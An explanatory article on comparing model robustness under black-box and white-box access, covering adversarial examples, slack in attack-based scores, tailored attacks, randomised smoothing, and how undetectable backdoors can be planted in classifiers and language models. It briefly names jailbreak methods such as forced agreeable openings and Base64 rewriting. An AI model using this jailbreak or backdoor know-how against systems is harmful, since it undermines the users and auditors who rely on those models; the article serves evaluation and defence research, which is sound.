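# Black-box and white-box testing of model robustness, and when each allows a fair comparison

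## Robustness, access and scores

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when something disturbs its inputs. A robustness test alters inputs and records when the model starts to fail. A black-box test uses only the inputs sent to a model and the outputs it returns. A white-box test also uses the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its internal activity, or its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as its input changes. This difference in access matters when comparing models with different architectures (designs), because they may have few internal parts in common. For example, a convolutional network, a transformer and a set of decision trees can all take in a picture and return a label, but they share little internal structure.

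### Natural disturbance and deliberate attack

Some disturbances to a model's input come with ordinary use, and others are deliberate. A driving system has to recognise the same road in rain, in snow and after dark, and its designers can prepare for that, for instance by adding pictures taken in those conditions to the training data. Researchers call an input an adversarial example when someone has altered it on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, reproduces a well-known case from 2014 in which researchers changed the pixels of a school bus photograph so slightly that a person hardly notices, and a convolutional network then labelled it "ostrich" with high confidence.

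Language models also face both natural errors, such as typos, and deliberate attacks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, generated typos that follow real keyboard layouts and tested 18 open models on them. With about one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on a multiple-choice test fell from over 50 to about 45, while their score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another barely changed. A deliberate attack is often a jailbreak, a change to the prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, mention two simple jailbreaks: adding an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase, and rewriting the request in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters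 and digits.

A model's accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on disturbed ones. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the most accurate of 41 models on clean inputs lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a closely related model, though this result rests on a single random set of typos in 500 samples. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that the larger of two networks was more accurate on clean tissue images but not consistently better under defocus and similar faults. Resistance to random noise also does not imply resistance to attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared the two on real data and found a large gap.

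### Levels of access

With hard-label access, the most limited level, a tester sees only the system's final decision. Each further level of access makes other methods possible.

| Access | What the tester obtains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only (hard-label) | One label or one finished answer per input | Test sets, hand-written attacks, search by trial and error |
| Scores | A probability or confidence for each possible answer | Estimates of the gradient, from how scores shift after small changes to the input |
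| Partial internal knowledge (grey-box) | Some internals, such as the activity of inner neurons | Attacks that work on internal activity as well as on the input |
| Full weights and gradients (white-box) | Everything inside the model, with the freedom to retrain it | Attacks that follow the exact gradient; study of internal mechanisms |
| Records of training | Data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a failure back to the data or to a decision in development |

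Training records are somewhat separate from the other kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls them "outside-the-box" access because a tester may have the weights without the records, or the records without any way to query the model.

Authors disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Brunner counts scores as black-box information. Casper and colleagues put sampling probabilities under grey-box access, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, without the model's weights. If a system returns scores to its users, those scores are outputs, and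 a test that relies on them is still a black-box test. For any result labelled "grey-box", a reader has to check what access the tester had.

Attacks need many more queries when a model returns only its decision than when it also returns scores. A small change to an input usually shifts a probability slightly but seldom changes the label, so most label-only queries give the tester almost no information. Brunner reports that attacks using scores had come down to fewer than 15,000 queries per adversarial example on a large image task, while estimating gradients from labels alone often took millions. Whether an attack is feasible can therefore depend on the tester's query budget, the number of inputs they may send for each test case.

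Outside testers of commercial models mostly have the levels of access listed near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least that much. Testing time can also be short. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with the model before its release.

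### The tester and the imagined attacker

Every test of deliberate attack assumes an attacker, real or hypothetical. A threat model is a description of what this attacker knows, wants and may change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) distinguish three kinds of attacker in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*: one with full knowledge of the model, one who can query it without knowing it fully, and one who must prepare the attack without any queries. They also separate targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer.

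A tester with white-box access can still run a black-box test. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) had the weights of four image classifiers, but they used a search that needs only output probabilities to find images that the models would classify differently. They did this partly to avoid gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although the model still has easy adversarial examples.

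A tester who can only send queries cannot directly carry out the attack of someone who has stolen the weights. They can instead prepare an attack on a surrogate model that they can inspect, then try the result on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because models often share weaknesses. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples carry over, depending on the two models and the data. A low success rate may therefore reflect a badly chosen surrogate. If the tester can query the target, they can improve the match by training the surrogate on the target's outputs.

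An attacker's access can also grow, so a company that tests only against attackers without inside knowledge is relying on its system's details staying secret. Brunner recounts that in 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used previously unknown software flaws to enter a Tesla's operating system and reverse-engineered its lane detection. They then placed markers on the road that made the car change into a lane that could have had oncoming traffic.

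### The size of a change

To say how robust a model is, a tester needs a measure of how much an input has changed. An image is a list of numbers x, one for each pixel or colour value, and an attack adds a list of changes δ = (δ₁, …, δₖ). Two measures dominate:

- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₖ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₖ|), the largest change to any single value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L-infinity change of 0.1 means that no value has moved by more than a tenth of the scale.

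The minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail. For a model f and an input x with correct label y,

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where x + δ must still be a valid input.

A toy classifier takes the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "day" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 4 and "night" otherwise. A daytime picture with the values (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the output is correct. To change it to "night", an attacker must lower the sum by 1. The smallest change by the L2 measure is to darken the pixels in proportion to their weights, the first by 0.12 and the second by 0.16. This lowers the sum by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the distance is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20. The L-infinity measure counts only the larger of the two changes, so the smallest change is to darken both pixels equally, by 1/7, or about 0.14.

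The two figures describe the same picture and the same classifier, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated measure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that if a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack within some L-infinity limit may be instructive but does not refute that claim.

Neither measure matches what people see very well. Brunner blended a husky into a photograph of a lighthouse with an L-infinity change of only 0.06, yet the husky is plainly visible. The problem is worse for text because a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt, and testers of language models usually don't measure distance at all.

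### From single inputs to a score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attack can change each input by at most a fixed limit ε. It equals the fraction of inputs whose minimal adversarial distance d(x) is greater than ε. An input the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero, so at ε = 0 this fraction is the ordinary accuracy.

The choice of ε can change the outcome of a comparison. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε, because the curves of two models may cross. When they varied ε for 20 defended models on a standard set of small images, 17 moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. A score can also be defined without choosing an ε. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) scored each model by the median, over the test images, of the smallest L2 change that any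 of the chosen attacks had found. This measures how much an attacker must change a typical image, but not how many images fail immediately.

The usual robustness measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been reached. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and its errors affect the score.

### What a success and a failure show

A successful attack disproves a classifier's robustness for that input at that distance. How the attacker found the altered input doesn't matter, because anyone can check it by sending it to the model. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because it can fail either when no adversarial example exists within the distance limit or when it searches badly. Any distance that an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance.

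The two-pixel picture shows how this affects a comparison. Suppose a tester with hard-label access and five queries darkens only the first pixel, using repeated halving to approach the point where the answer flips. Against the classifier above, the queries set that pixel to 0, 0.3, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625, and the smallest change found that flips the answer is 0.6 − 0.2625, or about 0.34. The comparison also includes a decision tree whose only rule is to answer "day" whenever the first pixel exceeds 0.35. The table gives the results, including the slack, which is the factor by which the change an attack finds exceeds the minimal adversarial distance.

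| Classifier | Minimal adversarial distance (L2) | Distance found | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.05 |

The test used the same procedure and budget on both models, and each distance it found is a valid upper bound on the smallest change that defeats the model. The distances still rank the models in the wrong order, because darkening one pixel is the best possible attack on the tree but a poor one on the weighted sum. With a limit of 0.3, the weighted sum would seem to withstand attack, although a change of 0.20 defeats it.

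Even with white-box access, a single attack can overstate a model's robustness. Reznik and colleagues report the accuracy of their four classifiers on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations subject to an L-infinity limit of 4/255. ResNet-101, a convolutional network, scored 71.0% on clean images, 46.5% under a 100-step gradient attack, and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The gradient attack alone therefore overstated its robustness by at least 4.3 points. For Swin-L, a transformer, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points between the two tests, from 63.9% to 62.3%. The four models ranked in the same order under both, but the gradient attack overstated their robustness by different amounts. Architecture may not be the reason, because ResNet-101 was also much smaller and had a shorter training schedule.

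A tester can run many attacks and keep the smallest successful change for each input as an upper bound on the smallest change that could succeed. Adding an attack can tighten this bound but never loosen it, and Scionis and colleagues build their method on this property. The bound still depends on which attacks were run, so high robust accuracy may mean a strong defence or a weak set of attacks. Telling the two apart requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no change below a certain size can succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that any successful attack gives an upper bound, but that a lower bound is hard to obtain.

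A failed attack can be evidence of robustness, but it proves nothing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong the evidence is when a language model gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 prompts. This result favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, which a determined attacker's prompts need not be.

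For such an attacker, Kaur's argument depends on how much more often an attack succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If it would succeed 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% against the safe one, a single failed attack provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. A failed attack provides no evidence if the success rate would be 90% against both.

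## Why black-box tests are said to compare models fairly

To compare a convolutional network with a decision tree, a tester needs an attack that works on both. Gradient-based attacks don't work on the tree, because its output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that uses only final decisions can run on either model. Brunner argues from this that hard-label access allows "a direct and fair comparison" of very different classifiers.

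### Brunner's argument

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the defence as well as the model. Researchers therefore tend to build a new attack to defeat each new defence, and that attack often fails against other defences. According to Brunner, white-box research is now so fragmented as a result that its attacks and defences are hard to evaluate in a single benchmark.

A hard-label attack can't exploit a model's internal details, so its designer has to make it work on as many systems as possible. It can run unchanged on any system that returns a single discrete decision, including commercial services whose owners keep the weights private. Brunner's examples include neural networks, decision trees and older computer-vision pipelines, for which white-box attacks are difficult to design. He concedes that the black-box attacks available to him were either slow or unreliable, and much of his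 dissertation develops a more efficient one.

Brunner calls his attack "adaptive" because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. In most of the literature, "adaptive" means that a person has adjusted the attack to a particular model or defence, which is the kind of specialisation Brunner wants to avoid.

The 2018 *Adversarial Vision Challenge* also showed attackers only the models' decisions. Its organisers wanted the test to be realistic, and deployed systems such as autonomous cars don't reveal gradients or confidence values. They also wanted to avoid false impressions of robustness, because gradient masking or a little built-in noise stops most attacks that use internal information. They let attackers query the models because of their experience with a 2017 competition that didn't allow queries. Attackers there had to prepare generic adversarial examples for many models at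 once, and a model can resist these more easily than an attack aimed at it.

Unlike Brunner, the competition's organisers wanted models to face attacks designed specifically against them. They considered this the real test of a model, and they let attackers keep improving their methods against the leading models. Attackers with limited access can still tailor their attacks to a model, and a tester with full access can run one fixed attack on every model.

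### Same decisions, same score

One part of the argument has an exact form. Suppose that two classifiers, f and g, return the same label for every valid input. A hard-label attack picks each query from the earlier queries and their answers:

xₙ₊₁ = A(x₁, f(x₁), …, xₙ, f(xₙ)).

Suppose models f and g make the same decision on every input, and the same hard-label attack runs against both. The first query doesn't depend on the model, so both models receive the same query and give the same answer. The attack chooses each later query from the earlier answers, so the queries and answers remain identical until the budget runs out. Both runs end with the same altered input, at the same distance from the original. A hard-label score therefore depends only on which decision the model makes for each input. Architecture, weights and training can affect the score only by changing those decisions.

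This guarantee holds only if each model always gives the same output for the same input and keeps no memory of earlier queries. If the attack makes random choices, the tester must use the same random seed for both models or compare averages over many runs. The budget must limit the number of queries rather than the running time, because a slower model would answer fewer queries in an hour. If the attack uses a surrogate model, it must use the same one for both models.

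A standard white-box attack offers no such guarantee. Most neural classifiers compute a raw score zᵢ for each label and return the label with the highest one. They turn the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of labels. Suppose a daytime picture gets a raw score of 2 for "day" and 1 for "night". The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying all raw scores by 1,000 gives 2,000 and 1,000, so the label is still "day", and no other picture changes its label either. But the probability of "night" falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. In the single-precision arithmetic that networks typically use, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0.

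The usual gradient attack tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct label. With two labels, y and w, the gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + p_w∇z_w.

For the original classifier, the two coefficients are −0.27 and 0.27, which gives the attack a direction to follow. For the rescaled classifier, both are zero, so the attack stays at its starting point. The rescaled classifier gives a usable gradient only for pictures whose two original raw scores are within about 0.1 of each other. The two classifiers have the same minimal adversarial distance for every picture, yet the attack could succeed against the original and fail against the rescaled one, making it look robust.

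Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published classifier whose gradients vanished almost everywhere. Dividing its raw scores by a constant made a gradient attack on it far more effective. In their main tests, an attack using the cross-entropy loss left the classifier with a robust accuracy of 79.7%, while versions using a loss that rescaling doesn't affect left it with 41% to 45%. A white-box tester can therefore correct for rescaling, but only after recognising the problem, whereas a tester with hard-label access doesn't need to correct for it.

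Rescaling can also be a side effect of a defence. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how defensive distillation, a training method once thought to protect networks, masked the gradients by enlarging the raw scores.

### Why access to scores weakens the guarantee

If an attack uses probabilities, it no longer gets the same outputs from the original and the rescaled classifier. For the daytime picture, the original returns 0.73 and the rescaled one returns 1, and from then on the attack may send different queries to each.

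The rescaled classifier also gives the attacker less information. Suppose a small change to the picture reduces the lead of "day" over "night" from 1 to 0.99. The original classifier's probability for "day" drops from 0.731 to 0.729, so the attacker can see that the change helped. In the rescaled classifier, the lead drops from 1,000 to 990, and the probability is 1 both times. Rounding the original classifier's probabilities to whole percentages would hide the change just as well, because the attacker would see 73% before and after.

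Attacks that use confidence scores offer a weaker guarantee. They give the same result for two models that return the same scores for every input, but may give different results for two models that only make the same decisions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that some forms of gradient masking, such as thresholding a model's outputs, also stop attacks that rely on confidence values. A defence has fewer ways to block hard-label attacks by accident, because these use only the model's decisions, although the same paper names randomised models as the most common case in which gradient-free attacks fail.

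### Same procedure, unequal strength

The guarantee applies only to models that make identical decisions, and the models people want to compare seldom do. When their decisions differ, slack can also differ between them, as it did for the two-pixel classifiers.

Suppose model A has a minimal adversarial distance of 1.0 and model B has one of 1.2, so B is 20% more robust. If an attack has a slack of 1.5 on A and 1.1 on B, the tester reports 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 for A and 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 for B. A therefore seems 14% more robust than B.

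To see when a ranking survives, write d for the minimal adversarial distance, s for the slack and r = s·d for the reported distance. If B is truly more robust, the report ranks it first when s_B·d_B > s_A·d_A, or

s_A / s_B < d_B / d_A.

In the example, the left side is 1.36 and the right side is 1.2, so the models' ranking reverses. Only the ratio of the slacks matters, so an attack with a slack of 10 on both models would have ranked them correctly.

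Testers rarely know the slack, but they may have reason to believe that it never exceeds some value S. Since slack is never below 1, the true ratio between two models is then at least the reported ratio divided by S. A reported lead of more than a factor of S is therefore enough to establish a real lead. If S is 1.5, A's reported lead of 1.14 is too small to do so. The same rule works for median distances over a set of images, because slack between 1 and S can raise a median by at most a factor of S.

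Even equal slack can produce a wrong ranking when models are compared by robust accuracy. If an attack has the same slack s on every input, it succeeds within a limit ε only when the minimal distance is at most ε/s. The reported robust accuracy at ε is then the true robust accuracy at ε/s. With a slack of 2, a test at a nominal limit of 8/255 compares the models at 4/255. If their accuracy curves cross between those two limits, the test ranks the models in the wrong order for 8/255.

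There is good evidence that slack differs between real models. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, attacked 16 image classifiers with one white-box method and one hard-label method, using 1,000 images. Their measure is the half-distortion, the size of change at which a model's accuracy falls to half its original value. They express it as a root-mean-square change on the 0–255 brightness scale. Three of their convolutional networks show how much the gap between the two methods can vary:

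| Model | White-box half-distortion | Hard-label half-distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| Dual Path Network | 0.08 | 3.82 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 2.56 | 9.88 | 4 |

The white-box figures are also upper bounds, so the hard-label figures are too high by at least roughly these ratios. The Dual Path Network ranks above AlexNet under the hard-label attack but below it under the white-box attack. The specially trained ResNet-50 ranks first under both.

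One likely reason is the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where a model's answer changes. *BlackboxBench* (2023) explains that white-box attacks can compute the direction of attack from the model, while black-box attacks have to estimate it. How well the estimate works may depend on the boundary's shape. Maho and colleagues suggest that one of their two scores measures how close images lie to the boundary and the other measures how complicated the boundary is. In their discussion, they link the white-box score to closeness and the hard-label score to complexity, but in their conclusion they reverse the two.

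Slack can differ even when the architecture is the same. Croce and Hein tested two defended WideResNet-28-10 classifiers. Under Square Attack, a score-based black-box method, the first appeared slightly more robust, with a robust accuracy of 66.9% compared with 66.6% for the second. Under the full AutoAttack battery, which includes Square Attack, the first fell to 36.5% and the second only to 59.5%.

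How much this slack matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a company wants to know which of two services holds out longer against an outsider who uses a certain attack and can send 1,000 queries, it can compare the reported distances directly, however large the slack. Those distances don't show which service would hold out longer against a better attack.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

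To test models by the same procedure, a tester has to hold at least six things equal: the inputs, the success criterion, the distance measure, the query budget, the output format and the tuning of the attack.

The tester should use the same images for every model. If the tester drops the images that each model already gets wrong, the models end up with different test sets. Keeping those images makes a less accurate model also look less robust. Maho and colleagues avoid this by reporting ordinary accuracy and half-distortion separately.

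The success criterion can greatly change the distance. Brunner shows a photograph of a minibus that a classifier labels "pickup truck" after an L2 change of 0.67. Getting the same classifier to label it "traffic light" took a change of 7.92, almost twelve times as much. The models should also choose from the same set of labels, because a model with many similar labels is easier to push into a small mistake.

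Distances between original and altered images can be compared across models only if they are measured in the same unit. Most image models take brightness values between 0 and 1, but Maho and colleagues note that some use −1 to 1 or −3 to 3. A change of 0.1 covers 10% of the first range, 5% of the second and less than 2% of the third. They recommend measuring changes on the original 0–255 scale, after rounding the altered image to whole brightness levels. The rounding matters because an attacker can only submit an actual image, and a very small change may disappear when rounded.

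Giving every model the same query budget does not ensure a fair comparison, because the budget may be too small. When Maho and colleagues ran four hard-label attacks on one network, two had stopped improving by 3,000 queries, while the other two were still improving after 5,000. If the distances are still falling when a test ends, the result partly reflects the speed of the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) objects to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power for a similar reason, arguing that a defence is no more robust because it takes ten seconds to defeat instead of one. A fixed budget makes sense if the real service limits queries. Otherwise, the tester should continue until the distances level off, or report them for several budgets.

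The output format matters because confidence scores make attacks easier. Brendel and colleagues attacked two image-recognition models from the company Clarifai, which returned these scores along with the names of brands or celebrities, but their attack used only the names. A tester can likewise withhold the scores from an attack to compare a service that returns them fairly with one that doesn't.

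Tuning is the hardest to equalise. Maho and colleagues complain that papers rarely report an attack's settings, even though its power depends heavily on them. Testers can use the same settings for every model, but those settings may suit some models better than others. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to draw their attack's random steps generally depends on the model. Testers can instead use the same automatic tuning for every model. Brendel and colleagues' attack tunes its step size this way, taking smaller steps when far fewer than half of its trial steps along the boundary still fool the model and larger ones when half or more do. Automatic tuning keeps the procedure equal and may reduce differences in slack, but it can adjust only the settings that its designers thought to include.

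### The case for tailored attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* takes nearly the opposite view of fairness. Researchers developed existing attacks against existing models, so these attacks may work poorly on a new one, and no attack is strongest against every model. Testers should therefore assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. On this view, a fair comparison uses the strongest attack anyone can devise against each model. If testers found the strongest possible attack on each model, the slack would be 1 for every model and the ranking would be correct, even though each model had a different test.

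*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for this position. The team examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The developers of almost all these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, often reusing one that had defeated an earlier defence. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Some of the team's tailored attacks used black-box methods, which the team found useful where a model's gradients were hard to follow.

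The reply is that nobody can equalise the effort that goes into tailoring. Tramèr and colleagues themselves conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", so the result depends on the skill, time and luck of the people who design them. It also depends on practical matters such as whether the developers have released their code. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions a team that spent five times as long rebuilding a set of defences as attacking them. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which proposes a way of detecting adversarial examples, tested its own method with adaptive attacks. It did not run the same attacks on competing methods, because such attacks are usually specific to one defence, so those results can't rank its method against the others.

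When attacks are tailored more effectively to some models than to others, they overestimate the models' robustness by different amounts, just as a fixed attack does. But a successful tailored attack is still valid evidence about the model it defeats, so it shouldn't be discarded for the sake of equal treatment. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both fixed and tailored attacks. It runs AutoAttack, which consists of three gradient attacks and one score-based attack, on every model in its public ranking. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, including tailored attacks by outsiders.

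To keep the fixed battery reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation for each input. They argue that such models need adaptive attacks that "can hardly be standardized". The first exclusion rules out ordinary decision trees, one of the architectures that Brunner wants to include. A hard-label ranking can include them, but it may be less accurate for models that the fixed battery can also test. Croce and colleagues report that an earlier ranking based on RayS, a leading hard-label attack, tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the models' original evaluations.

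## What can be proved from queries alone

A tester could prove that a classifier is robust on one picture by querying it with every permitted alteration of that picture and finding no error. But even a greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 3¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, if each pixel's brightness can change by at most one level. That is far too many to test. A proof from fewer queries needs either an extra assumption or a weaker claim.

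### A trigger that queries can't find

Choosing the queries carefully doesn't solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but it contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for changing its answers. For a fee, the company tells customers how to alter a few minor digits of an application so that the model approves the loan.

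The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company treats each input as a message m followed by a short remainder z, such as the lowest bits of some of the input's numbers. It then adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier. The model returns the original classifier's answer unless z is a valid signature of m, in which case it returns whatever answer the company wants. The company activates the backdoor by signing m and replacing z with the signature.

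A 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 512 of the 150,528 brightness values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, no value would change by more than 1/255, and the L2 change would be at most √512/255, or about 0.09.

The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, so any efficient way to do it would break the signature scheme. This holds however the tester chooses the queries, and whether the model returns labels or scores. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any of them. The proof also assumes that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

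This result means that a tester can't use queries alone to establish a maximum slack for a model from an untrusted source. Suppose the original classifier resists every L2 change below 2. With the backdoor, its minimal adversarial distance is at most 0.09, but an efficient attack without the key will still find nothing below 2, so its slack is more than 20. A tester can't distinguish the two classifiers by querying them.

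White-box access helps a tester notice this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the checker from someone who inspects the model. But the inspector still couldn't activate the backdoor, because the checker contains only the public key. Seeing inputs that other people have used to activate it wouldn't help the inspector make a new one either.

### A trigger hidden in the weights

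Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. It applies to networks trained with random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from a normal distribution. A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws weights that look normal, but for which gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. The sum of the cosines changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

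To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these weights from weights without one. An efficient way to do this would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard versions of that problem has no such algorithm.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some related problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm attacks certain structured lattices, whose algebraic properties make cryptographic systems more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems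 that use unstructured lattices, which lack those properties. Other results in the release strengthen the theoretical case for those systems.

The algorithm therefore doesn't appear to affect the assumption behind the second construction, which concerns arbitrary lattices. The title of Anthropic's paper, as given in Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), also mentions "integral lattices", which sounds closer to that assumption. But a fast way to find short vectors in every lattice would also threaten the unstructured systems, and Aaronson, writing just before the paper came out, described generic lattice problems as "apparently still standing". The signature construction is less exposed because it works with any secure signature scheme and so doesn't need lattices.

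The second construction covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, whereas practitioners usually train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. The malicious trainer also has to control the random numbers, so a customer who supplies them and verifies the computation can prevent the attack. Anyone who sees both an original input and its backdoored version can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

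An attacker who can tamper only with the labels of training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if training can teach a model a secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor. The proof assumes that the defender has white-box access and labelled examples of the trigger, but a tester limited to queries may never come across such an example.

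### A guarantee for the noise-averaged classifier

Randomised smoothing uses queries to a classifier f to prove robustness for a modified version of it, g. To label an input x, g adds noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise on each value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a radius within which no change can alter g's answer. If f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is greater than one half, the L2 radius is

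R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

To see why this works, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around x. An attacker who adds a change δ moves the whole cloud. At least 99% of the original cloud has the winning label. In the worst case, the other 1% lies beyond a flat boundary, directly in the path of the move. The winning label's share after the move is then

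Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A change of 0.5 reduces the winning label's share to 91%, a change of 1.0 to 63%, and a change of 1.16 to 50%. For any other shape of boundary, the winning label keeps at least as large a share after the same change, so the guarantee holds for any f.

In practice, the tester has to estimate p. They first send some noisy copies to identify the leading label, then count how often it appears in a fresh batch. This count gives a lower bound on p at a chosen confidence level. If all 299 copies in a batch get the same label, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, which is enough for the radius of 1.16. Even 100,000 unanimous answers would increase the radius only to about 2.0.

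Randomized smoothing requires only the model's final decisions, so it works for any architecture. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee in a general form that covers every function with two possible outputs.

Smoothing correctly ranks the two-pixel classifiers that the simple hard-label attack put in the wrong order. If the noise is 0.5 and noisy values may fall outside 0 to 1, the weighted sum labels 65.5% of the noisy copies "day" and the decision tree labels 69.1%. With enough queries to estimate these percentages precisely, the radii approach the true minimal adversarial distances, 0.20 and 0.25. The match is exact because both classifiers have a straight decision boundary.

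Suppose the tree has a second rule, so that it answers "day" only when the first pixel is between 0.35 and 0.85. The daytime picture has a first pixel of 0.6, so its minimal adversarial distance is still 0.25. But the noise keeps that pixel in this range only 38% of the time, so the smoothed tree wrongly answers "night". The guarantee applies only to the smoothed tree and doesn't show how robust the original is. Smoothed models may therefore rank in a different order from the originals. An owner who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version, which needs many runs of the original for each answer and can be less accurate.

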